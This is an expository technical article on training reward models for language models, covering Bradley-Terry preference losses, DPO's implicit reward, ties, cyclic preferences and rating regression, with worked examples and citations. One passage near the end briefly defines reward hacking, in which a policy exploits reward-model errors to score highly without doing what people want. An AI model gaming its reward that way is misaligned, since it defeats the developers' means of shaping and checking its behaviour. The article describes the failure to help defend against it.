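# Training reward models with Bradley-Terry preferences, DPO implicit rewards, and preferences combined with demonstrations

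## Reward models, preference pairs and demonstrations

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number that scores how good the response is. Developers use these scores after pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of documents. Pretraining gives a model knowledge and fluency, but answering a question well is a different task from continuing a web page. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so developers fit a reward model to judgments from humans or other language models, then use it to score far more responses than people could read. They can fit the reward model to choices between two responses, compute rewards from a language model trained on such choices, or fit the reward model to both choices and examples of good responses. These three methods share much of their theory but can produce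 different scores in practice.

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. An ordinary language model's last layer outputs a probability for every item in its vocabulary; developers replace that layer with one that outputs a single score. The reward model need not be the same size as the model it helps to train. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. OpenAI used reward models of 6 billion parameters even for a language model of 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training at the larger size could be unstable. The score has no natural unit or zero point, so a score of 2.3 means little until it is compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

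### What the scores are for

Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning. The language model generates a response, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

A second use, best-of-N sampling, involves no training. The language model generates N responses to one prompt, and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that a larger N raises the chance of drawing a strong response, but also of drawing one whose high score comes from an error in the reward model. Rejection sampling selects responses in the same way, but developers keep them as training data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists both uses alongside the filtering of existing datasets.

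Reward models can also label new preference data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses. In iterative versions of DPO, the current model answers new prompts, and the reward model ranks the answers to create training pairs for the next round. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) stress in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that the reward model then has to judge unfamiliar data, both because the new prompts may differ from those it was trained on and because the responses come from a model that keeps changing.

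Best-of-N sampling and labelling depend only on how the reward model ranks responses to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, so two reward models with identical rankings can produce different language models.

### Policies, the reference model and KL divergence

The literature on reward models treats a language model as a policy, a word from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the action is a response y to a prompt x, and π(y|x) denotes its probability. Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("learning" may split into "learn" and "-ing"), and they produce one token at a time, each conditional on the prompt and on every token so far. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product:

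π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

If a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. A response of several hundred tokens has a tiny probability even when every token is likely, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. They can compute this sum exactly for any response, as DPO's reward requires, even if a different model or a person wrote it.

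Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to change a policy after pretraining. Developers collect demonstrations, each a prompt with one response they consider good, and adjust the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. The policy learns by imitation, moving towards the distribution of responses that the demonstrators would write.

To say how far one policy lies from another, researchers use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a fixed comparison policy π₀, it takes each possible response, computes the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities, and averages these logarithms with the probabilities under π as weights:

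KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Suppose only two responses exist and π₀ gives each a probability of 0.5. If training moves the policy's probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, about 0.37 with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it would reach 0.69 if the policy put all its probability on one response. The divergence also depends on the order of the two policies. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that SFT amounts to minimising the divergence with the demonstrators' distribution first, which pushes the policy to cover everything the demonstrators do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback puts the policy first and a reference model second. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training, usually the model produced by SFT.

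### The three stages of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses demonstrations, preference pairs and a reward model in sequence, and the InstructGPT project is still a clear example. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to produce the data. In the first stage, the contractors wrote demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 training prompts.

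The second stage produced the reward model, using about 33,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model generated most of the responses, and a contractor ranked four to nine of them at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they had to keep all the pairs from a prompt together in training. The number of pairs in a preference dataset can therefore overstate how much independent information it holds.

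In the third stage, the policy answered about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updated the policy. The researchers subtracted from the score a penalty for diverging from the SFT model, with a weight β that controls the penalty's strength. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for such a penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it learned from, so a policy that drifts too far will receive meaningless scores. Without a penalty, the policy may also collapse to a few high-scoring answers.

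Labellers preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time. In this pipeline, the demonstrations affect the reward model only through the SFT model, which provides the reward model's starting parameters and most of the responses for ranking. The loss used to fit the reward model contains only preference pairs.

### One prompt in both forms

Zeng and colleagues illustrate both kinds of data with the same prompt, in which a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration consists of the prompt and one answer, which advises the student to acknowledge the delay politely and offers a draft with an apology and a new date. The preference pair consists of the prompt, the same answer marked as chosen, and a second answer marked as rejected: "Just say you were busy and didn't have time."

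The demonstration gives an absolute judgment that this answer is good enough to copy, without comparing it to a worse one. Raising the probability of the polite draft must lower the probability of other replies, since probabilities sum to one, but the data doesn't show which replies should become less likely. It doesn't distinguish a slightly stiff reply from an insulting one, because it contains neither. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, regard this as a particular weakness in safety-related tasks, where a model needs to learn the exact limits of what is permissible.

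The pair marks the rude answer as the worse of the two, but it gives no information about responses outside the pair. A third answer that advises the student to invent an illness might be better or worse than either. The pair also doesn't show that the chosen answer is good, since a labeller who faces two bad answers still picks one. It doesn't show why the labeller chose that answer, either. In the professor example, the chosen answer is both more polite and longer, so a reward model could fit the pair by scoring length. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found a strong correlation between the length of a response and its reward.

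Rafailov and colleagues observe that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, which is plausible, since picking the better of two emails takes less effort than writing one. But Li and colleagues describe high-quality data of either kind as hard to obtain, and they base their case for using both on this scarcity. If good preference pairs are scarce, a reward fitted only to pairs will be poor, and it won't use the evidence about what people want in the demonstrations the developer already has.

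Preference pairs and demonstrations can each be converted into the other. Deleting the rejected response from a pair leaves a demonstration, and Li and colleagues did this in one set of experiments, using 10,000 chosen responses from a public preference dataset. Such a demonstration is the better of two model outputs and may be much worse than what an expert would write. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a method that Zeng and colleagues review, turns demonstrations into pairs. The current policy generates its own answer to each demonstration's prompt, and training treats that answer as the rejected one. This requires no human preference label, but it assumes that the demonstrator's answer is better than the model's.

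### Three objectives for one score

An objective, in this setting, is the quantity that training maximises or minimises in order to arrive at a reward.

The Bradley-Terry objective trains a separate network on preference pairs so that the gap between two responses' scores predicts how likely a person is to choose one over the other.

DPO trains the policy itself on the same kind of preference pairs. Its implicit reward for a response measures how much more probable the response is under the trained policy than under the reference model.

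Demonstration-augmented preference learning fits one reward to both preference pairs and demonstrations, so that chosen responses score higher than rejected ones and a policy that optimises the reward also gives the demonstrations high probability. Li and colleagues call their version Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF). It draws on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour by assuming that the behaviour was close to optimal.

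### Pairwise accuracy and fair comparison

Pairwise accuracy is the usual measure for all three. It is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. Random scores give 50%. Because only the order of the two scores counts, the measure applies equally to a separate network and to a ratio of probabilities, whose raw scores are on unrelated scales. It therefore also ignores margins, so a chosen response that scores slightly higher counts as much as one that scores far higher.

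The accuracy a reward model can reach depends on where the labels come from. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers in the InstructGPT project agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The project's reward models predicted preferences with 72.4% accuracy for labellers whose judgments were in the training data and 69.6% for labellers whose judgments were not. Both figures are close to the rate at which the labellers agreed. Because people disagree, Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling for older preference test sets at 60 to 70%. They built the RewardBench benchmark largely from pairs in which the chosen response is better for a reason that someone can check, such as a bug in the rejected code.

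An accuracy figure also reflects much besides the objective. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, all with the Bradley-Terry objective, and varied the starting model, the preference data and the training settings. Their test asks for the best of four responses, so chance is 25%. The best run for each combination of starting model and data averaged anywhere from 62.0 to 76.1 across six domains. Some of the contrasts within that range isolate a single choice:

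| What changed | What stayed the same | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data: Tulu mix, Skywork mix, both | Tulu 8B SFT as starting model | 63.5, 66.7, 68.2 |
| Starting model: Tulu 8B SFT, Llama 8B Instruct, Qwen 7B Instruct | Both data mixes | 68.2, 72.8, 73.3 |
| Size: Llama 8B Instruct, Llama 70B Instruct | Both data mixes | 72.8, 76.1 |

A gap of four or five points between a Bradley-Terry model and a DPO model on a public leaderboard could therefore come entirely from the data or the starting model. A fair test of the objectives has to hold both fixed. Lin and colleagues did this for two of the three objectives by training both kinds of reward from the same starting models on the same pairs. However, they trained the separate reward models for one pass over the data and the DPO models for two, at a lower learning rate. That is defensible, since settings that suit one objective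 may work badly for another, but it means that such a comparison can only approximately isolate the effect of the objective.

Demonstrations make it harder to compare the three objectives fairly. A method that learns from both pairs and demonstrations uses data that the other two objectives cannot use, so higher accuracy might come from the extra data rather than from how the method combines the two sources. Starting every reward from the same SFT model partly corrects for this, provided that SFT used the same demonstrations. The demonstrations then have some influence on all three rewards, and the comparison comes closer to testing whether they help more in the reward objective than in the SFT stage before it.

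## Estimating a reward from pairwise preferences with the Bradley-Terry model

In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a way to turn the results of paired comparisons into one score per competitor. Elo ratings in chess work similarly. In RLHF, the competitors are two responses to a prompt, and a labeller chooses the winner. The model relates these choices to the responses' unobserved scores.

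### From noisy judgments to a probability

Labellers in the InstructGPT project disagreed on more than a quarter of pairs, which could not happen if they all chose the response with the higher reward. Random utility models explain this disagreement by adding noise to the rewards. A labeller who compares A and B perceives r(A) + ε_A and r(B) + ε_B, and picks the response with the larger value. Zeng and colleagues take the two noise terms to be independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve for which the probability of a draw below t is exp(−e^(−t)).

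Write Δ for the margin r(A) − r(B). The labeller picks A when ε_B is less than ε_A + Δ. For a given value t of ε_A, this happens with probability exp(−e^(−t) e^(−Δ)). To average over ε_A, multiply by its density, e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)), and integrate over t. Substituting u = e^(−t) leaves a simple integral from zero to infinity:

P(A over B) = ∫ exp(−u(1 + e^(−Δ))) du = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = σ(Δ)

The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. It equals 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.88 at a margin of 2. The odds in favour of A are e^Δ to 1, so the margin Δ is the natural logarithm of the odds.

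Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain what the Bradley-Terry model assumes about annotators. Each response has a fixed true value, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it and then always makes the same choice. The probability σ(Δ) comes from drawing an annotator at random. Gaussian biases would give Thurstone's older model, which uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. Researchers prefer the logistic curve partly because the mathematics is easier. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) starts from a probability distribution over each response's score and recovers Bradley-Terry as a special case.

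The model can predict the outcome of comparisons that nobody has made. If A beats B in 3 of 4 comparisons and B beats C in 2 of 3, the odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, so the margins are ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Margins add, which puts A above C by ln 6 ≈ 1.79, and the model predicts that A beats C with probability 6/7, or about 86%. This prediction depends entirely on the assumption that one number per response explains every choice. If labellers later compared A with C and split evenly, no three scores could match all three rates, and the best fit would only approximate them.

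### The loss and its gradient

To fit a reward network r_φ with parameters φ, developers make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Equivalently, they minimise the average negative log-likelihood over pairs, where y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one:

L(φ) = −E[log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l))]

This is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. With Δ now standing for the chosen score minus the rejected score, the gradient for a single pair is:

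∇L = −(1 − σ(Δ)) × [∇r_φ(x, y_w) − ∇r_φ(x, y_l)]

A training step moves against this gradient, which raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The pair's weight in that step is 1 − σ(Δ), the probability that the current network assigns to the rejected response being preferred.

| Margin Δ | Loss | Weight 1 − σ(Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
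| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A pair's gradient weight rises towards 1 as the network ranks the pair more firmly against its label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) is therefore mistaken in placing the largest gradients at pairs with similar scores. Some pairs with large weights are hard cases that the network still has to learn. Others have wrong labels, which push the network in the wrong direction more strongly as it improves.

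The gradient also shows where the margins in the example come from. A won three of its four comparisons with B. Each of A's wins pushes the margin Δ up with weight 1 − σ(Δ), and B's single win pushes it down with weight σ(Δ). These cancel when 3(1 − σ(Δ)) = σ(Δ), so σ(Δ) = 3/4 and Δ = ln 3.

Now suppose that a labeller compared A and B only once and chose A. Nothing pushes the margin down, and the upward weight shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. A larger margin therefore always gives a lower loss, so no finite margin is best. Training pushes the predicted probability of choosing A toward 1, as if everyone would make the same choice. This is the usual case because most pairs in language-model datasets have only one label. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier warning by Azar and colleagues about the same problem in DPO, where Bradley-Terry probabilities can lead to overfitting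 if the sampled preferences are deterministic.

### The network and its runaway margins

A reward model computes all its scores with one network, so the scores can't be adjusted independently. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), a single linear layer computes the score from the network's internal vector at the token that ends the response, when the network has processed the whole prompt and response. During training, the network scores the chosen and rejected responses separately, and the loss uses the difference between the two scores. A response's score therefore doesn't depend on the response it is compared with, and swapping the two only reverses the sign of the difference. The networks range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

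Sharing parameters across pairs limits the margins somewhat. If two similar pairs have opposite labels, the network can't easily widen both margins, so it fits margins in between. But a large network can often fit nearly every label in its training set, and once it ranks all the pairs correctly, multiplying every score by a constant above 1 lowers the loss further.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early, commonly after one pass over the data (an epoch), as in Lin and colleagues' experiments. Another is to change the loss. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace much of the failure on unfamiliar inputs to an excessive spread in the lengths of the networks' internal vectors. A linear layer converts these vectors into scores, so a longer vector gives a more extreme score even if its direction stays the same. Adding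 a regularising term to the Bradley-Terry loss improved accuracy by more than 5% on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models.

### What the pairs leave undetermined

Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves every margin for that prompt unchanged, so the choice probabilities and the loss stay the same too. The same holds for any constant c(x) that depends only on the prompt. Zeng and colleagues note that the likelihood has no unique maximum unless the reward of one reference response is fixed.

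The network's starting parameters and the course of training determine these constants, which carry no information about quality. The best reward model in HelpSteer2-Preference gave scores between −33.50 and 2.65 to the responses in RewardBench. The constants shift the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, so in principle they do no harm in best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore use such a model to keep the best of ten answers to a prompt, but not to keep every answer above some fixed score.

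The noise in labellers' judgements sets the scale of the score. The derivation used a standard Gumbel distribution; if labellers were twice as noisy, the same differences in quality would produce margins half as large. A margin therefore measures how reliably people agree that one response is better, which may differ from how much better it is. For example, a small arithmetic slip that every labeller notices can produce a larger margin than a serious flaw that half of them miss.

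### One comparison per response

Sports leagues have another advantage over preference datasets, because every team plays many matches. Sun and colleagues contrast preference datasets with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of competing language models. One analysis of the arena covered 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, with over 26,000 matches per model on average. Recovering N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A preference dataset with N responses typically has N/2, since each response appears only once, and no chain such as A–B–C connects one pair to another.

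Sun and colleagues justify using such data on the grounds that a reward model estimates a function of the text, so similar responses receive similar scores and a comparison between two responses carries information about others. The data would be useless if each response had its own independent score. They analyse a small network whose inputs are embeddings, fixed vectors that summarise a prompt and response. They prove that the network's fitted margins approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided that the true reward exists and varies smoothly with the embedding, the annotators' noise is logistic, and few pairs have preference probabilities close to 0 or 1.

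The last condition matters because the log-odds curve is steep near probabilities of 0 and 1. An error of one percentage point, from 0.98 to 0.99, moves the margin from 3.9 to 4.6. Pairs of nearly equal responses are therefore best for measuring margins, although annotators also get these pairs wrong most often.

This result answers the worry about sparse data well, at least for small networks on fixed embeddings. The proof assumes rather than shows that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Developers also usually train the whole language model, which changes the embeddings as well as the scores.

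### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that Bradley-Terry solves a harder problem than necessary. Best-of-N sampling only needs a reward that ranks responses correctly, a property they call order consistency, and any increasing transformation of the true reward preserves this ranking. Their alternative labels every chosen response 1 and every rejected response 0, trains an ordinary classifier on single responses rather than pairs, and uses the logarithm of the predicted odds as the reward.

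*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (ICLR 2025, oral) compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two public datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied the preference labels, with controlled amounts of noise added. Each new reward model then picked the best of 500 responses, and the existing model scored that choice. The classifiers usually did better, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 38%. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, which is consistent with the heavy weight its loss gives to misranked pairs. Human preference data probably have a higher error rate than that, given how often labellers disagree. However, the labels in these experiments were simulated,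 and the rewards came from small models trained on fixed embeddings.

The evaluation also used only best-of-N sampling. Reinforcement learning maximises an average reward, so it depends on the distances between rewards as well as their order. In an example from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), three responses have Bradley-Terry rewards of 0, ln 9 ≈ 2.20 and ln 2 ≈ 0.69. One policy gives the first response two-thirds of the time and the second one-third of the time. Another always gives the third. Their average rewards are 0.73 and 0.69, so training would favour the mixed policy. If the reward model gave the second response 2.00, the order would stay the same, but the mixed policy's average would fall to 0.67 and training would favour the policy that always gives the third.

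Munos and colleagues constructed the example for a different purpose. The Bradley-Terry model describes these preferences perfectly, yet with probability 50/99 people would prefer the policy that always gives the third response. Even with exact rewards, the policy with the higher average reward can therefore lose slightly more than half of its comparisons. This requires the available policies to be restricted, since always giving the second response would beat both, but a strong KL penalty can approximately impose such a restriction.

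Sun and colleagues also question the custom of comparing only responses to the same prompt. Two answers that a model generates for one prompt are often about equally good, which makes the label nearly random. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more, and in the experiments such pairs produced better reward models, especially when the same-prompt answers were very similar. These comparisons would also determine the constants c(x). However, the simulated annotator scored every answer on one scale, and a person choosing between a good email and a good proof may not have such a scale.

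### Preferences that run in a circle

Giving each response a single score implies that preferences are transitive, so if most people prefer y1 to y2 and y2 to y3, most must also prefer y1 to y3. Munos and colleagues give an example of three annotators whose individual preferences are transitive but whose combined preferences are not. Each annotator privately scores three responses and always prefers the one with the higher score.

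| Response | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| y2 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| y3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Suppose that, of three annotators, 1 and 3 prefer y1 to y2, 2 and 3 prefer y2 to y3, and 1 and 2 prefer y3 to y1. An annotator drawn at random then has each of these preferences with probability 2/3. No reward function can match all three majority preferences, because it would have to satisfy r(y1) > r(y2) > r(y3) > r(y1). Changing the noise distribution or training a larger network doesn't remove this contradiction. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the responses equal scores and predicts 50% for every comparison.

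Munos and colleagues prove that, when no Bradley-Terry reward matches the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward also depends on the distribution of sampled responses. In the example, if y3 is very rare, the comparisons between y1 and y2 dominate, and y1 ends up about 0.69 above y2. If y1 is very rare instead, and y2 and y3 are equally common, y2 ends up 0.69 above y3, with y1 halfway between them. The order of y1 and y2 reverses even though the annotators' preferences are the same. This is a problem for RLHF, where the reward model is trained on responses from one policy and then scores those of another.

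Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward can reproduce all majority preferences if and only if there is no such cycle. In a simulation with three responses, cycles occurred in about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings. With n responses and at least three labellers, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for some positive constants, so it approaches 1 as n grows. This holds if everyone's ranking is random, and also if better responses are more likely to rank high, provided that the weights measuring their appeal stay within fixed bounds.

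The theorem guarantees at least one cycle among many responses, which is much weaker than showing that cycles affect most comparisons. Because the weights are bounded, a large set of responses must contain many that are almost equally appealing, and cycles arise most easily among these. A reward can misrepresent preferences among these responses and still separate good answers from bad ones. The result is more troubling for questions on which people hold conflicting values, because the groups of people behind a cycle may have strong preferences.

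Pairwise data also can't show whether annotators disagree with one another or are each inconsistent. The annotators above hold three different, fixed rankings, but a crowd of identical people who each preferred y1 to y2 with probability 2/3, and so on around the circle, would produce the same rates. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairs. Individuals may be inconsistent too, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) cites psychological research on this going back to 1969.

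One alternative to a single score is the preference model of Munos and colleagues, which takes both responses as input and outputs the probability that one beats the other, so it can represent a cycle. Wang and colleagues trained models to read two responses and name the better one, using the same preference data as for their Bradley-Terry models. The best of them reached 90.0 on RewardBench, against 92.7 for the best Bradley-Terry model trained from the same starting point. They suggest that comparing two responses at once is harder to learn. However, their training set was small, and RewardBench consists largely of pairs with a checkable answer, for which cycles should be rare.

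Another response is to keep the score but use it only for ranking. *Mind the Gap* (2026) studies preference losses without assuming that Bradley-Terry is true. It gives consistency guarantees, meaning roughly that reducing the training loss also reduces ranking errors, with extra terms for the error that even the best available reward can't avoid. That error never disappears when preferences form a cycle. The guarantees justify using the loss to learn a ranking, but they don't show that the scores are anyone's true utilities.

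### Ties and the strength of a preference

The standard model has no place for a labeller who considers two responses equally good. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, adopt an extension that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. It adds a parameter θ of at least 1 and gives A a clear win with probability

P(A over B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + θ e^(r(B))) = σ(Δ − ln θ)

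The probability that B wins has the same form with A and B exchanged, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. When θ = 1, the probability of a tie is zero and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Suppose θ = 2 and the true margin is 1. A wins 58% of comparisons, B wins 16%, and 27% are ties, with rounding. If the form doesn't allow ties and labellers choose at random when they see no difference, A's share rises to 71% and B's to 29%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices estimates a margin of 0.90 instead of 1. Liu, Ge and Zhu prove that forced choices always shrink margins, by at most ln[(1 + θ²)/(2θ)], which is 0.22 here.

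The shrinkage never changes the order of two responses, so under this model it can't reduce pairwise accuracy. It does affect uses that depend on the size of reward differences, such as reinforcement learning. The bigger risk may be the assumption that labellers choose at random when responses tie. If they tend to choose the longer response instead, the reward model will learn to score longer responses higher. Liu, Ge and Zhu found that models trained with ties did better than models trained without them, but language models supplied the ties because human datasets that record them are scarce.

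Wang and colleagues did not allow ties, partly to make annotators look harder for small differences. Their data offer some support for this choice. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time, so forcing a choice revealed differences that the five-point ratings missed. The researchers averaged several annotators' judgments and excluded the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero, so the reward model was not trained on the pairs that people found hardest to separate.

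A pairwise choice also doesn't record how strong the preference was. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) covers a generalised Bradley-Terry family that accepts graded comparisons, such as any number from −1 to 1, and reduces to the standard model when only the two extremes are allowed. HelpSteer2-Preference tests simpler ways of using preference strength.

### Choices against ratings

Rating regression is the main alternative to Bradley-Terry for training a scalar reward model. Annotators rate each response separately, and the network learns to predict the rating by minimising the squared error. This removes the unknown constant by giving the score a fixed meaning, such as 4 for perfectly helpful and 0 for not helpful. Earlier comparisons of the two approaches used different prompts and responses for each, so nobody could tell whether differences in the results came from the objective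 or the data.

Wang and colleagues removed that obstacle by collecting both kinds of label for the same responses. Their annotators rated each response and also stated which of the two was slightly better, better or much better. After filtering, 6,766 pairs remained for training. The researchers trained all the models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tried three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss, where m is 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference:

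- Regular: −log σ(Δ)
- Margin: −log σ(Δ − m)
- Scaled: −m log σ(Δ)

If the network already separates a "much better" pair by a margin of 2, the regular loss gives that pair a weight of 0.12. The scaled loss triples the weight to 0.36, as if the pair appeared three times in the dataset. The margin loss gives it 0.73, because the network's margin is still below the required 3. The scaled loss uses the annotators' ratings of preference strength without assuming that one step on their scale equals one unit of reward.

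Regression on the helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench. The Bradley-Terry models scored as follows:

| Loss | Trained from the original language model | Trained from the helpfulness regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best pure Bradley-Terry model trails regression by 0.3 points, and Wang and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. That seems right, because sampling error alone is about half a point with 2,985 test pairs and an accuracy near 93%. The choice of loss made a larger difference, with the scaled loss scoring 1.2 points above the other two. The researchers conclude that the format of the labels matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in them.

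For the combined models in the right-hand column, they first trained a regression model on the ratings, then continued training it on the preference pairs. Only training with the scaled loss improved on the initial regression model. They then applied ExPO, which takes the change in parameters from one model to another and extends it in the same direction. Extending the change by a factor of 1.52 raised the score from 93.7 to 94.1. The combined models learned from two sets of labels, so part of their advantage may come from the additional information rather than the order of training.

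Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, use the same combination to defend against reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model to earn high scores without doing what people want. They prove that reducing the squared error of individual scores also lowers an upper bound on the errors in ranking pairs, so ratings can help a model that developers will judge on comparisons. Accurate rankings don't guarantee a low squared error, since adding 10 to every accurate score makes the error large without changing any ranking.

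## How DPO turns a language model into a reward model

DPO trains an ordinary language model, with no extra layer for a score. Anyone who has kept the reference model can still compute a reward for any response by comparing the probabilities the two models assign to it. Rafailov and colleagues derive this reward by writing the optimal RLHF policy as a function of the reward, then solving that equation for the reward.

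### The best policy for a known reward

In its last stage, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises, averaged over prompts,

E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

This is the policy's average reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref. Suppose for now that the reward r is known and that the policy can assign any probabilities at all. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and writing out the KL divergence gives, for one prompt,

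E_π[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β]

Rafailov and colleagues then define a new distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

The numerator takes each response's probability under the reference model and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x), known as the partition function, adds up these numerators over every possible response, so dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. In terms of π*, the quantity to minimise becomes

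KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimal policy is π*.

For example, a prompt might have two possible responses, each with probability 0.5 under the reference model, with rewards of 0.2 and 0. If β = 0.1, the exponential factors are 7.39 and 1, Z is 4.19, and the best policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If β = 1, the penalty for departing from the reference is ten times as large, so the probabilities move only to 0.55 and 0.45.

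Zeng and colleagues point out that researchers studying human choice use the same formula to describe a decision-maker who maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a default. The penalty can represent a limited capacity to process information.

Nobody can compute π* from the formula for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^510 responses of 100 tokens.

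### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its own best policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The intractable sum Z(x) remains, but only in the term β log Z(x), which depends on the prompt and not the response. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so this term cancels.

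In the example with β = 0.1, the first term is 0.1 × log(0.88/0.5) = 0.057 for the better response and 0.1 × log(0.12/0.5) = −0.143 for the worse one. Both are lower than the original rewards of 0.2 and 0 by β log Z(x) = 0.143, so the difference between them is still 0.2.

In practice the reward behind people's preferences is unknown, and so is its best policy. DPO puts a trainable policy π_θ in place of π* and inserts the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss:

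L(θ) = −E[log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])]

The implicit reward r̂(x, y) = β log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] replaces the separate network's score. RLHF would next use reinforcement learning to optimize a policy for the fitted reward. DPO skips that stage because π_θ is always the best policy for its own implicit reward.

The gradient for one pair closely resembles the one for a separate reward model:

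∇L = −β σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) × [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)]

Each step raises the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, and the factor σ(…) weights the pair as before. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the chosen response's log-probability and lowering the rejected one's without this factor. On Reddit posts, this produced summaries that broke down into a single word repeated dozens of times.

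### What the representation theorem guarantees

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a constant c(x) for each prompt x. Pairwise preferences can't determine c(x). Equivalent rewards have the same best policy because the factor exp(c(x)/β) appears in both the numerator and Z(x) and cancels.

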